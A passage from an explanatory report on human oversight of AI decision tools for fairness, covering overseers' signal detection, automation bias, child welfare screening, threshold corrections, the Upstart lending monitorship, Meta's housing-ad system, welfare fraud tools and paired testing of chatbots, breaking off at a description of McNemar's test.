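The remaining results are less affected by the number of cases and less encouraging. When the chart was present, participants' agreement with the AI hardly changed, and they found the system significantly harder to use. After watching a video that explained the chart, participants correctly answered how biased the AI was 65% of the time and whom it was biased against 60% of the time. Daish and colleagues call this a high degree of understanding, but guessing between two options would score 50%.

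The study doesn't show that bias charts are useless. A fair test would repeat the study with 16 cases in every condition and charts that describe a real model.

### Noticing unfairness and being ready to object

A recruiter can fail to overturn an unfair rejection because it looks fair, or because the recruiter has doubts but is reluctant to object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates these causes using signal detection theory, introduced in the section on records. Sensitivity is how well someone distinguishes unfair outputs from fair ones. Response bias is how readily that person objects, given the same evidence.

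*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)]

H is the hit rate, the share of unfair rejections the recruiter objects to. FA is the false-alarm rate, the share of fair rejections the recruiter objects to. Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A higher d′ means greater sensitivity, and a lower c means greater readiness to object.

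Imagine that a recruiter reviews 100 rejections, of which 20 are unfair:

| | Objects to unfair rejections | Objects to fair rejections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| After a general warning | 16 of 20 (80%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| With better evidence about each case | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 1.7 | 0 |

The general warning makes the recruiter object more often but no more accurately. It leads to four more correct objections and 16 more mistaken ones. Better evidence, such as a list of the reasons for each score, leads to the same four correct objections without the extra mistakes.

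A selection ratio works like the general warning, because it does not show which rejections to overturn. The sensible response to a bad ratio is usually to investigate and change the tool, but a recruiter who handles single cases may have no power to do that.

The Joint Research Centre's professionals had better evidence than that, because they could see how much gender had added to or taken from each grade. They could have ignored gender's contribution and compared the rest of each grade. They seem to have failed to correct for the bias more because they were reluctant to object than because they couldn't see it, which fits what the interviewees said about company loyalty.

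In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the best threshold for objecting depends on how rare errors are and how bad it is to miss one compared with objecting needlessly. In the screening example, Group B receives 304 rejections a month. If the 24 that reflect the gap were all unfair, fair rejections would outnumber unfair ones by about 12 to 1. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the recruiter should object only to a rejection whose features were at least 12 times as common among unfair rejections as among fair ones. If missing an unfair rejection were 12 times as bad as objecting needlessly, the recruiter should object even when the features were only slightly more common among unfair rejections.

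These calculations require a definition of an unfair output, and Langer and colleagues stress that choosing the standard is part of the task. The decisions described in the section on measures had a selection ratio of 0.80 but satisfied predictive parity. An overseer who objected to the tool would score a hit under the first standard and a false alarm under the second. An employer that trains its overseers without choosing a standard cannot tell whether they are improving.

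### Automation bias

Automation bias affects how overseers weigh evidence. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps users weigh hypotheses. Users reached similar overall accuracy with both, but those who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding, and experts did too. An employer that checked only its recruiters' accuracy would miss this difference, even though it could change which applicants the mistakes harmed.

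From the Joint Research Centre's results, Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an AI, rather than automation bias, a tendency to defer to it. Yet the generic AI still turned a preference for women into a preference for men. Algorithm aversion and automation bias call for different remedies, since advising people to trust the tool less would make them more likely to override a fair AI as well as a biased one.

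In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the EU's AI Act names. They also argue that the Act is partly wrong to make providers responsible for keeping overseers aware of it. Automation bias has organisational and personal causes as well as technical ones. For example, a software company can design a screen that doesn't push recruiters towards "accept", but only the employer can give them enough time to read the applications.

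They add that the duty would be hard to enforce. To prove that a recruiter relied too heavily on the tool, a regulator would need to know what the right decision was, and often nobody does.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that merely adding a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes, often because organisations implement oversight badly or give the person too little control. It also says organisations should not use the human's presence to deflect responsibility.

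### Child welfare staff in Allegheny County

The best-known field evidence for human oversight comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, staff decide whether to investigate the family. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records such as earlier welfare reports and criminal history. Staff can disagree with the score. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, but a supervisor can override this.

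Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared staff decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child who scored 15 or more. They found that the gap between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points under the tool alone, but was 9 points under the staff's decisions.

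The county then sent them corrected data, and the researchers published new figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022):

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
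| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The correction did not change the main finding, but it did change a finding about accuracy. In the original data, the tool alone would have predicted later reports and foster placements better than the staff did. In the corrected data, it would have done slightly worse, with 48.4% of decisions correct compared with 50.4% for the staff. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate.

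Interviews and observation of 13 staff in 2021 helped explain the smaller gap. Many thought the tool gave high scores to families because they had often dealt with public agencies, which is more common among poor and Black families. Staff paid more attention to the current allegation, such as whether there was food in the house, and often discussed difficult reports with colleagues. Five caseworkers said they took account of racial bias in who gets reported. Others had no such aim, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

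This is good evidence that experienced staff with real authority do not simply copy a score, but weaker evidence that they corrected a bias they had been shown, because the screen displayed a risk score and no comparison by race. The researchers showed staff the group figures only in the interviews, years after the decisions.

The comparison's baseline is also unusual, because the county never let the tool decide alone. The gap when staff used the tool was almost the same as before it was introduced, so staff may have carried on much as before. A technical fault also gave staff some wrong scores until late 2017, while the researchers used corrected ones, so some apparent disagreements with the tool may not have been real. A smaller gap is fairer only if the extra investigations of Black children would have been unwarranted, which Cheng and colleagues could not establish.

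*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) calls the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical". It instead compares decisions before and after the tool's introduction, using records from 2010 to 2020, and finds that the racial gap in investigations fell by 3.3 points from about 11. Most of the change came from high-risk reports, for which an investigation had become the default. On this account, the tool made the staff more even-handed, rather than the staff making the tool more even-handed. Two of the three authors helped to develop the tool, so independent confirmation is desirable, but the longer period of data makes this the stronger before-and-after comparison.

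In a field experiment elsewhere, Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) gave child protection staff access to a risk score for randomly chosen cases. Racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children fell when staff had the score. Grimon and Mills suggest that an outside benchmark may weaken the stereotypes people use when they lack other information. But Black children made up only about 4% of the children in that system, as Rittenhouse and colleagues note, so the result is based on a small group.

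Human discretion can also widen racial disparities. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which judges did this by departing from an algorithm's bail recommendations. The child welfare staff may have done better because of their training, their habit of consulting each other or the information they had, but the study cannot separate these explanations.

Experience may matter too. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline staff, found that newer workers' decisions followed the risk scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. If this pattern holds in other fields, an employer could become less able to correct its screening tool as recruiters who worked without it leave.

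### What changes when people read group figures

The recruiters, parole judges and child welfare staff in these studies all decided individual cases, whereas a person reading the employer's dashboard has to decide whether a month's figures justify an investigation and perhaps stopping the tool. How well people judge individual cases is little guide to how well they would make that decision. A caseworker can spot a misleading score by reading the file, but a table of selection rates doesn't contain the details needed to explain its figures.

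The 1994 experiment on how people read salary tables comes closer to the second job, but its subjects did not have to act or deal with repeated alerts.

Many interfaces give users little to read. In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) examined eight products for automated machine learning (AutoML), which lets people without specialist training build predictive models. Four had graphical interfaces, including DataRobot and Dataiku, and four were code libraries. Narayanan used them as a non-expert in human resources might, trying to find bias, correct it and write a report.

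Very few of the tools included dashboards that compared groups using measures such as the demographic parity difference. Only a few gave visible alerts or explanations, and few had built-in ways to monitor bias after launch. Most showed final figures without explaining what had caused a disparity. Users of the code libraries often had to write their own code or add other software to compare groups at all.

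Narayanan concludes that the products rely too heavily on users to find and fix bias. That seems right for the products examined, but the conclusion comes from inspecting interfaces, not from studying recruiters at work. The inspection shows which features were missing or hard to find, but not whether people would use them well. Products built for monitoring may also offer more than tools for building models do.

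### Too many alerts

Overseers can stop paying attention to even a good dashboard. After many alerts have turned out to be unimportant, people tend to ignore or dismiss new ones, which is called alert fatigue. This is partly reasonable, because an alert from a system that is usually wrong is weak evidence of a problem.

Imagine that the software company monitors 40 employers, each with as many applicants as the one in the screening example. The tool treats both groups equally at 39 of them, but has a true selection ratio of 0.70 at the other. The company uses the simple rule of alerting whenever a measured ratio falls below 0.80:

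| | Weekly checks | Monthly checks |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts expected per check | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Real alerts expected per check | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 15% | 77% |

With weekly checks, someone at the company receives about five alerts a week, and six out of seven are false alarms. After a few months, that person may start closing each alert after only a glance, including the one that matters. Monthly checks produce about one alert a month, which is usually real, but the affected applicants may wait a few weeks longer for anyone to notice the problem.

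In signal detection terms, frequent false alerts make overseers less ready to object, while better statistics improve the evidence behind each alert. Asking tired overseers to be more vigilant changes only their readiness to object. A clear rule about what must happen after an alert might help more, since it leaves less to the overseer's mood and addresses the professionals' complaint that nobody had told them when to intervene.

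An employer can test its own overseers with made-up monthly reports. It could prepare 40, 10 with a real disparity and 30 with only chance variation, and ask the overseer after each one whether to investigate. The answers would give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. If the overseer caught all 10 disparities, d′ would be infinite, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding half a case to the hits and a whole case to the total. This changes 10 out of 10 to 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

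The employer could show half of its overseers the selection rates in a table and the other half a chart with confidence intervals, using the same 40 reports for both. Any difference between the two groups would then come from the display or the people, and not, as in the parole study, from the number of cases. But overseers who know they are being tested will probably pay more attention than they do in their normal work, so it would be better to mix a few of the made-up reports with the real ones.

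## Correcting a disparity, and what happened in documented cases

An overseer who believes an alert and wants to act cannot tell what to change from a selection ratio of 0.80 alone, and many organisations have not decided in advance who should do what. Rao and colleagues noted that one participant in the NIST workshops found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others wanted agreed deviation thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction.

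### Finding the cause

A fault in the records is the easiest explanation to test. Suppose 80 of group B's 400 applications are empty duplicates that a faulty upload page created and the tool rejected. Without them, the tool selected 96 of 320 people, or 30%, and the gap disappears. But if the empty files belong to 80 real people whose documents the page lost, the gap is real. The employer then has to repair the page and ask those people to apply again, because retraining the tool would not help.

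If the records are sound, the software company can separate the effect of a new model version from the effect of a change in applicants. It runs both versions on both months' applications. Suppose group A's selection rate is 30% every time, while group B's varies:

| Group B's selection rate | Last month's applicants | This month's applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 30% | 28% |
| New version | 26% | 24% |

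The update lowers group B's rate by 4 percentage points whichever applicants the company uses, and the change in applicants lowers it by 2 points. In real cases, the two effects seldom add up so neatly. The employer usually cannot run this comparison itself, and the company can run it only if it kept the old version.

Next, the company can look for the cause of the gap by removing one feature at a time and rescoring the applications. Suppose the new version deducts points for career breaks. Without that deduction, the tool would select 488 people from group A and 116 from group B, raising the ratio to 0.95. This method can miss the cause when several features carry the same information. If the tool also counted years of continuous employment, removing either feature alone might change very little.

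If the gap appears only in the final decisions, the problem lies with the recruiters instead of the tool.

### Choosing a response, and who can order it

| Response | In the screening example | Who can usually order it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the tool | Recruiters read all 2,000 applications | The employer's overseer | About 330 hours a month at ten minutes each |
| Return to the old version | Group B's rate rises to 28% | The software company | Loses whatever the update improved |
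| Retrain | The new model ignores career breaks | The software company | Takes time and may create other gaps |
| Change the pass mark for everyone | More people reach an interview | The employer, if the settings allow it | May not narrow the gap |
| Send some rejections to a person | A recruiter reads the affected cases | The employer | Depends on the recruiter's judgement |
| Accept the disparity | The employer keeps the lorry licence requirement | A senior manager with legal advice | The reasons may stop being true |

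An employer can stop using a biased tool or work around it, but can rarely repair it. An employer that substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act. A purchase contract that gives the software company a deadline for investigating disparities would therefore be more useful than another dashboard chart.

While it waits, the employer can have a recruiter read the 28 rejections that the career-break deduction caused, 8 in group A and 20 in group B. This takes less than five hours a month and applies the same rule to everyone. Reviewing all 304 of group B's rejections would take ten times as long and give group B an opportunity that group A does not get.

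Suspending an AI system is the right response to a serious fault, but it does not guarantee equal treatment. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who worked without an AI also showed preferences based on gender and nationality.

An employer that accepts a disparity should record which practice causes it, what evidence justifies that practice, which alternatives it tried and when it will review the disparity again. Without that record, the employer may have done no more than close the alert.

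None of these changes helps people whom the tool has already rejected. Rao and colleagues quote a participant who asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" In hiring, this is sometimes possible. The employer can invite the 28 people to interview if the vacancies are still open and its log holds their inputs and scores.

The next month's ratio is weak evidence that a correction worked, because alerts tend to follow months when the ratio was low by chance. Suppose the true ratio is 0.90 and the employer acts whenever a monthly ratio falls below 0.80. Chance alone will trigger an alert in about one month in ten. The following month's ratio then has about a 90% chance of being above 0.80 even if nobody changes the tool. The employer needs several months of data, or a test of the old and new versions of the tool on the same applications, before it can conclude that the correction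 worked.

### One correction tested on eight datasets

A popular technical remedy leaves the model alone and changes the pass marks. ThresholdOptimizer, a function in the free fairness toolkit Fairlearn, chooses a separate cut-off for each group so that a chosen measure comes out equal. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla tried it in eight evaluations, covering criminal justice, incomes, lending, health care and education among other subjects. With two or three kinds of model in each, there were 21 combinations of model and evaluation:

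| Gap in selection rates before the correction | Combinations | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Between 5 and 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Less than 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Here the selection rate is the share of people for whom the model predicts the outcome, which in the lending data is a default. Narla suggests measuring the existing gap first and being wary of correcting a small one.

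The five failures among the large gaps were measurement problems. Four came from the COMPAS data and a set of census income records, where very small groups determined the result. The COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so changing the decision about one person could greatly change the gap between the highest and lowest rates. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the correction narrowed the gap in all four cases.

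The fifth failure involved a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, that predicted students' results. It had memorised its training records, reaching 100% accuracy on them, and ThresholdOptimizer chose the cut-offs using those same records. The cut-offs did not suit new students, and the gap grew from 23.5 to 36.3 points. When Narla chose the cut-offs using records the model had not seen, the gap fell to 0.7 points. That exact figure means little, though, because the dataset had only 395 students. If a fifth of them formed the test set, chance alone would give two equally treated groups an average gap of up to about 9 points.

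The warning about small gaps has weaker support. All four cases come from lending data that group borrowers by income or type of business, neither of which is a protected characteristic in discrimination law. Of the three gaps that widened, one rose from 1.8 to 1.9 points, and the largest rise was from 0.9 to 3.1 points. The screening tool's gap of 6 points falls in the middle row of the table, where the only evidence is three models of one medical survey. Two of the eight evaluations use the same law school records. If those records are counted once, the correction narrowed 6 of 11 or 7 of 12 large gaps, depending on which evaluation is kept.

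A lender that monitors only the ratio between groups can also miss a change that makes results worse for all of them. On data from Lending Club, an online lender, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The correction brought the ratio to 0.97, but the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%. Only 20% of the borrowers in the data had defaulted. Part of the increase came from a change in what the cut-offs were meant to optimise, and Narla did not separate the effect of that change from the effect of the fairness rule.

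ThresholdOptimizer also decides some cases at random. Identical runs gave different results until Narla fixed the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices. An employer that used it might have to tell a rejected applicant that an identical applicant from the same group was accepted by chance.

Narla also tested whether a CUSUM monitor could detect a corrected model slipping back, using a series of simulated observations in which the gap moved 60% of the way back to its old size. The monitor flagged nine of the 21 combinations almost at once, because the correction had never brought their gaps below 10 points. Seven or eight steps into the simulated shift, it flagged another five, and it never flagged the remaining seven. These figures reflect the monitor's settings and don't show how often corrected models slip back in real use.

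### Legal limits on group-specific pass marks

To apply a separate cut-off to each group, the tool needs every applicant's group as an input when it makes the decision. Separate cut-offs are almost entirely prohibited in hiring in the United States. Since 1991 Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-off scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers could argue about whether a screening score is such a test, but an applicant from group A who scored 68 and lost to an applicant from group B who scored 66 would have a simple claim of intentional discrimination.

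Credit law has the same difficulty. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) explains that using a protected characteristic as a variable in a credit model is generally unlawful, even without a disparate impact. The same is true of a close proxy, meaning a variable that predicts the outcome solely or largely because it correlates with the characteristic. The rule therefore still applies to a lender that sets pass marks by postcode if it chose the postcodes to stand in for race.

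EU law allows some positive action, but in *Kalanke* (1995) the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in fields where women were under-represented. The AI Act permits the use of sensitive data to correct bias only in exceptional cases. That permission is an awkward basis for group-specific pass marks, because the employer would need to know every applicant's group every month.

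A safer method uses group data only for testing. The company builds several models, without giving any of them the applicant's group, and compares their accuracy and selection ratios. It then adopts a model that works adequately and produces a smaller disparity. Two people with the same application get the same score, whatever their groups. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court objected to discarding exam results after people had sat the exam, but it said employers may consider beforehand how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity. That distinction favours choosing the model before applicants depend on its results. However, the Justice Department's recent hostility to disparate-impact law makes even this choice less secure than it was.

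### Upstart and the search for a fairer model

Upstart runs an American lending platform where banks and investors fund the loans. Its models use borrowers' education, among other information, to predict whether they will default or repay early. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lenders' use of education data might penalise graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed the findings. That December, Upstart agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax and two groups of statistical specialists examine its model.

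In the first of two steps, the monitor compared approval rates using estimates of applicants' race, and treated a ratio below 0.90 as large enough to matter if it was also statistically significant. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reported that the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021 and remained so a year later. Hispanic and female applicants also had lower approval rates in early 2022, but their ratios were above 0.90. The exact figures are confidential.

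A ratio below 0.90 did not establish a violation. It obliged the monitor, under its own method, to look for a fairer model that would serve the business adequately. The monitor changed the model's settings and tried different combinations of variables, which produced many candidates, and it examined two of them closely:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
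| Within the monitor's limit of 10 points | Yes | No |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The figures for offers and profit assume that Upstart's existing model predicts perfectly, which Relman Colfax knew was untrue. Its tests suggested that all three models predicted too many defaults. Model 2 was essentially as good as the existing model at identifying borrowers who would default, so there was little reason to fear that using it would leave more people with loans they could not repay.

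Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished, so the monitor could no longer recommend Model 2 and instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to later versions. An outside review that takes months will often describe a tool no longer in use, which is a good reason to build the search for alternatives into each update.

According to Relman Colfax, Upstart improved the tests it runs before every update, adopted the 0.90 trigger and began to look for alternatives whenever a disparity crossed it. Before the monitor's tests began, Upstart had switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average incomes. It adjusted the income figures so that colleges attended mostly by one racial group were on average equal to the rest. The monitor found no evidence that individual variables acted as close proxies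 for race, but its method could not detect proxies the model formed by combining variables.

Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how much accuracy a fairer model may lose. Upstart tested the existing model and the fairer alternative on the same data and asked whether the alternative was worse. The monitor asked whether the alternative's error fell within the likely range of the existing model's error. If the existing model's error score varied by 10 points between samples, and the alternative were about 5 points worse on every sample, Upstart would call the alternative worse and the monitor would call it comparable.

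Upstart's comparison is better for finding out whether a difference exists, because it tests both models on the same easy and difficult borrowers, but it does not show whether the difference matters. The monitor trained an alternative model that did 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the same period and only 0.4 points worse on later loans. That supports its view that small differences may disappear in use, although some information from the later loans was used to choose the alternative's variables. Still, a steady loss of 3.6% of profit would matter to an investor even if the error score normally varies by more.

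A more practical standard is the loss of accuracy that a company tolerates elsewhere, which Relman Colfax says some lenders already use. If a lender rebuilds its model only after performance has fallen by 5%, it can hardly call a 3% fall unacceptable when it results from a change meant to reduce a racial disparity.

Relman Colfax warned that lenders will rarely adopt an alternative model if it has to match the existing one exactly, and that even an elaborate testing programme may then become "window-dressing". Upstart answered that the monitor's standard would reduce accuracy too much and offered its own method of finding alternatives, which the monitor did not validate. Because of the cost, Upstart planned to use its method only when a disparity ratio fell below 0.80, while the monitor wanted it used from 0.90. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds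 race approval disparities* reports that the company also called the gap an industry-wide problem that reflects decades of racial inequality. That may well explain the gap, but it does not show whether a fairer model was available.

The monitorship, which ended with the March 2024 report, shows that outsiders with access to a company's data can find a disparity and a plausible remedy, but they could not make the company adopt the remedy.

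### Meta's housing adverts

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that Facebook's advertising system discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics in deciding who saw housing adverts. Meta settled within a week, according to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. It paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty, dropped an advertising tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and agreed to build a system to reduce the disparities. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced that this system, called the Variance Reduction System, launched for American housing adverts in January 2023 and would be extended to job and credit adverts.

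The system starts from the people who fit the advertiser's targeting choices and have seen any advert on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. It works out each group's share of everything these people saw, and compares it with the group's share of the times this advert appeared. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

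variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but 40% of an advert's appearances go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from their surnames and postcodes.

When the variance is too high, the system changes the advertiser's bids. Adverts compete in an auction for each appearance, and an advert's total value is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. A housing advert with a bid of 10, a 5% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.1 has a total value of 0.6, so it loses to a rival worth 0.65. Multiplying its bid by 1.2 raises the total to 0.7, and it wins.

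The part of the system that chooses this multiplier uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of variance, but does not receive the user's sex or race. This looks legally safer than a separate rule for each group. However, the summary must contain information that differs between the groups, because otherwise adjusting bids could not change the mix of people who see the advert.

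The settlement required a minimum share of adverts to stay within two limits on variance. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked the results every four months. Its figures for May to August 2024, in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), cover housing adverts that appeared more than 1,000 times:

| Share of adverts within the limit | Required | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
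| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta passed every test, but the tests allow larger relative disparities for small groups. By the same formula, the screening tool would have a variance of 3.3%, because group B makes up 20% of applicants and 16.7% of those selected. It would meet the stricter limit despite its selection ratio of 0.80. At a variance of 10%, group B could be selected at only 44% of group A's rate.

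The checking was also less independent than it sounds. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. It also tested parts of Meta's calculation on artificial data and found the results sensitive to how certain a race estimate has to be before Meta assigns a person to a group. Guidehouse accepted Meta's threshold of 50% because it is common practice. Its common use is a reason to think Meta did not choose the threshold to suit itself, but it is little evidence that the race estimates are accurate.

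Imana and colleagues tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They bought 36 pairs of adverts and labelled one advert in each pair as a housing advert, which switched the system on. The adverts were really for things like golf, hair products and university courses, and the audiences, drawn from North Carolina voter records, had equal numbers of Black and white people. In all 18 pairs used to measure variance by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

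Part of that success follows from the method. The researchers could not see the eligible shares, so they substituted the average result of the adverts with the system switched on, and adverts naturally lie close to their own average. The stronger evidence is that adverts with opposite appeal, such as golf and hair products, ended up with similar audiences.

With Meta's system on, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching the same number of people cost 12% more. Imana and colleagues looked more closely at six pairs of hair-product adverts, and in four pairs fewer people in each group saw the advert. The shares became more equal because viewing fell more in the favoured group than in the other. This loss was avoidable, since a different design, which splits an advert's budget, reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

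They also found three gaps in the settlement's terms:

- It counts appearances rather than people. Showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.
- It counts every advert above the minimum size equally. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all appearances, so Meta could in principle meet the race target while exempting most of what people see. There is no evidence that it did.
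- It does not forbid equalising by showing adverts to fewer people.

The correction was weaker for job and credit adverts, which Meta included voluntarily and without binding targets. When the researchers labelled the hair-product advert as housing, about 43% of its audience was Black. With a job or credit label the figure was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% with no label. This result comes from one advert and three repetitions, but it is what one would expect if Meta worked hardest where it had a legal target.

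*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) proposes a more basic change: asking users what kinds of housing, job and credit adverts they want instead of relying on the platform's idea of relevance. The settlement kept that idea of relevance and adjusted its results.

The Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight of Meta would last until 27 June 2026, a date that has now passed. Outsiders can still repeat the paired tests, which need only an advertising account and a modest budget, but they cannot see the figures that Meta had to give Guidehouse.

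### Two tools for checking welfare claims

Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check after correcting a disparity in it. The tool scored welfare applications and picked out those that city staff should investigate. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the project in June 2025. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The city gave different weights to the cases in the training data, and the gap shrank.

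Then the city ran a pilot on real applications in 2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November.

The correction may have failed because the training data came from past investigations of people whom caseworkers had chosen. A model that appears balanced on that group may not be balanced across all applicants. The pilot had too few cases to rule out chance, but the city did not need to settle that question, because the tool found no more errors than its staff did and so offered little benefit. A council that represents welfare recipients had opposed the project because it objected to treating applicants as suspects, a concern that equal error rates would not have resolved.

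The UK's Department for Work and Pensions made the opposite decision. It uses machine learning to select requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for staff to check for fraud. In December 2024 The Guardian reported that an internal fairness analysis had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. The department withheld details of which groups fared worse, and at that point had not analysed race, sex or religion.

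The department considered it reasonable to continue, mainly because a member of staff always makes the final decision on a payment. That decision comes too late to correct a disparity in whom the model flags. Suppose the model flags 8% of the honest claimants in one group and 4% in another, and staff clear every one of them. Nobody wrongly loses a payment, but honest claimants in the first group are twice as likely to face an investigation and wait for money they need. Staff who see only the flagged claims cannot notice this, and clearing the claims does not undo it. To reduce the disparity, someone would have to change whom the model flags.

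### How common such checks are

All four organisations at least measured disparities. Surveys of American hospitals give some idea of how many others do. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, to identify high-risk patients, for example. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked them for bias. So about 29% of all hospitals used such models and had checked them for bias locally.

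Most hospitals with models got them from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Hospitals that built their own models, belonged to a larger health system or had high profit margins were more likely to check their models. Patients at poorer hospitals, which buy models that others designed, may therefore have the least protection.

A later US government report on hospitals' use of predictive AI reported that about three-quarters evaluated at least some of their models for bias in 2024. The rise is encouraging, but the two figures may not be directly comparable, and both are self-reported. A hospital that tested one model once could answer yes. Neither figure shows how many hospitals repeat the test, or how many have ever changed a model because of the result.

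## Monitoring the outputs of language models

The hospitals' models and the screening tool give each person a score or a decision, which a monitor can count. Most language models produce text. Suppose the employer adds a chatbot to its careers page. Applicants ask it which jobs would suit them or how to explain a career break, and it answers in a few paragraphs. It doesn't select or reject anyone, but its advice may affect who applies for which jobs.

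### Why selection rates do not carry over

A selection rate measures how often people receive a favourable decision, and advice rarely contains such a decision. OpenAI's study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) points out that demographic parity applies only where a system makes a classification decision. The study examines fairness to the user, whereas most earlier research examined fairness to the people a system judges.

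Comparing all the answers women receive with all those men receive would not show whether the chatbot is biased, because the two groups may ask different questions. If women ask about part-time work more often, the chatbot will mention it to them more often, which may simply be good service. The employer also seldom knows who is asking. Even ChatGPT had access to a user's name in only about 15% of that user's chats in 2024. A single pair of differing answers proves little, because the same question can produce a different answer a minute later.

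### Paired tests

A paired test avoids these difficulties by inventing the users:

1. The tester takes a request that real users send.
2. The chatbot answers it twice, once for a name common in group A and once for a name common in group B.
3. The tester repeats this with many requests and many names.
4. The tester counts the pairs that differ in each direction and subtracts one count from the other.

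Suppose the employer tests its chatbot on 1,000 pairs of applicants who are identical except that one is from group A and the other from group B. For each applicant, it asks whether role X or role Y would suit them better. The screening tool selects 60% of applicants for role X and 20% for role Y. In 90 pairs, the chatbot suggests X to the applicant from group A and Y to the one from group B. In 50 pairs it does the reverse, and in 860 it gives both the same advice. The chatbot therefore suggests X to group A applicants 40 more times than to group B applicants, a difference of 4 percentage points.

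McNemar's test, the usual check for paired data, ignores the 860 pairs that agree and asks whether the rest split evenly:

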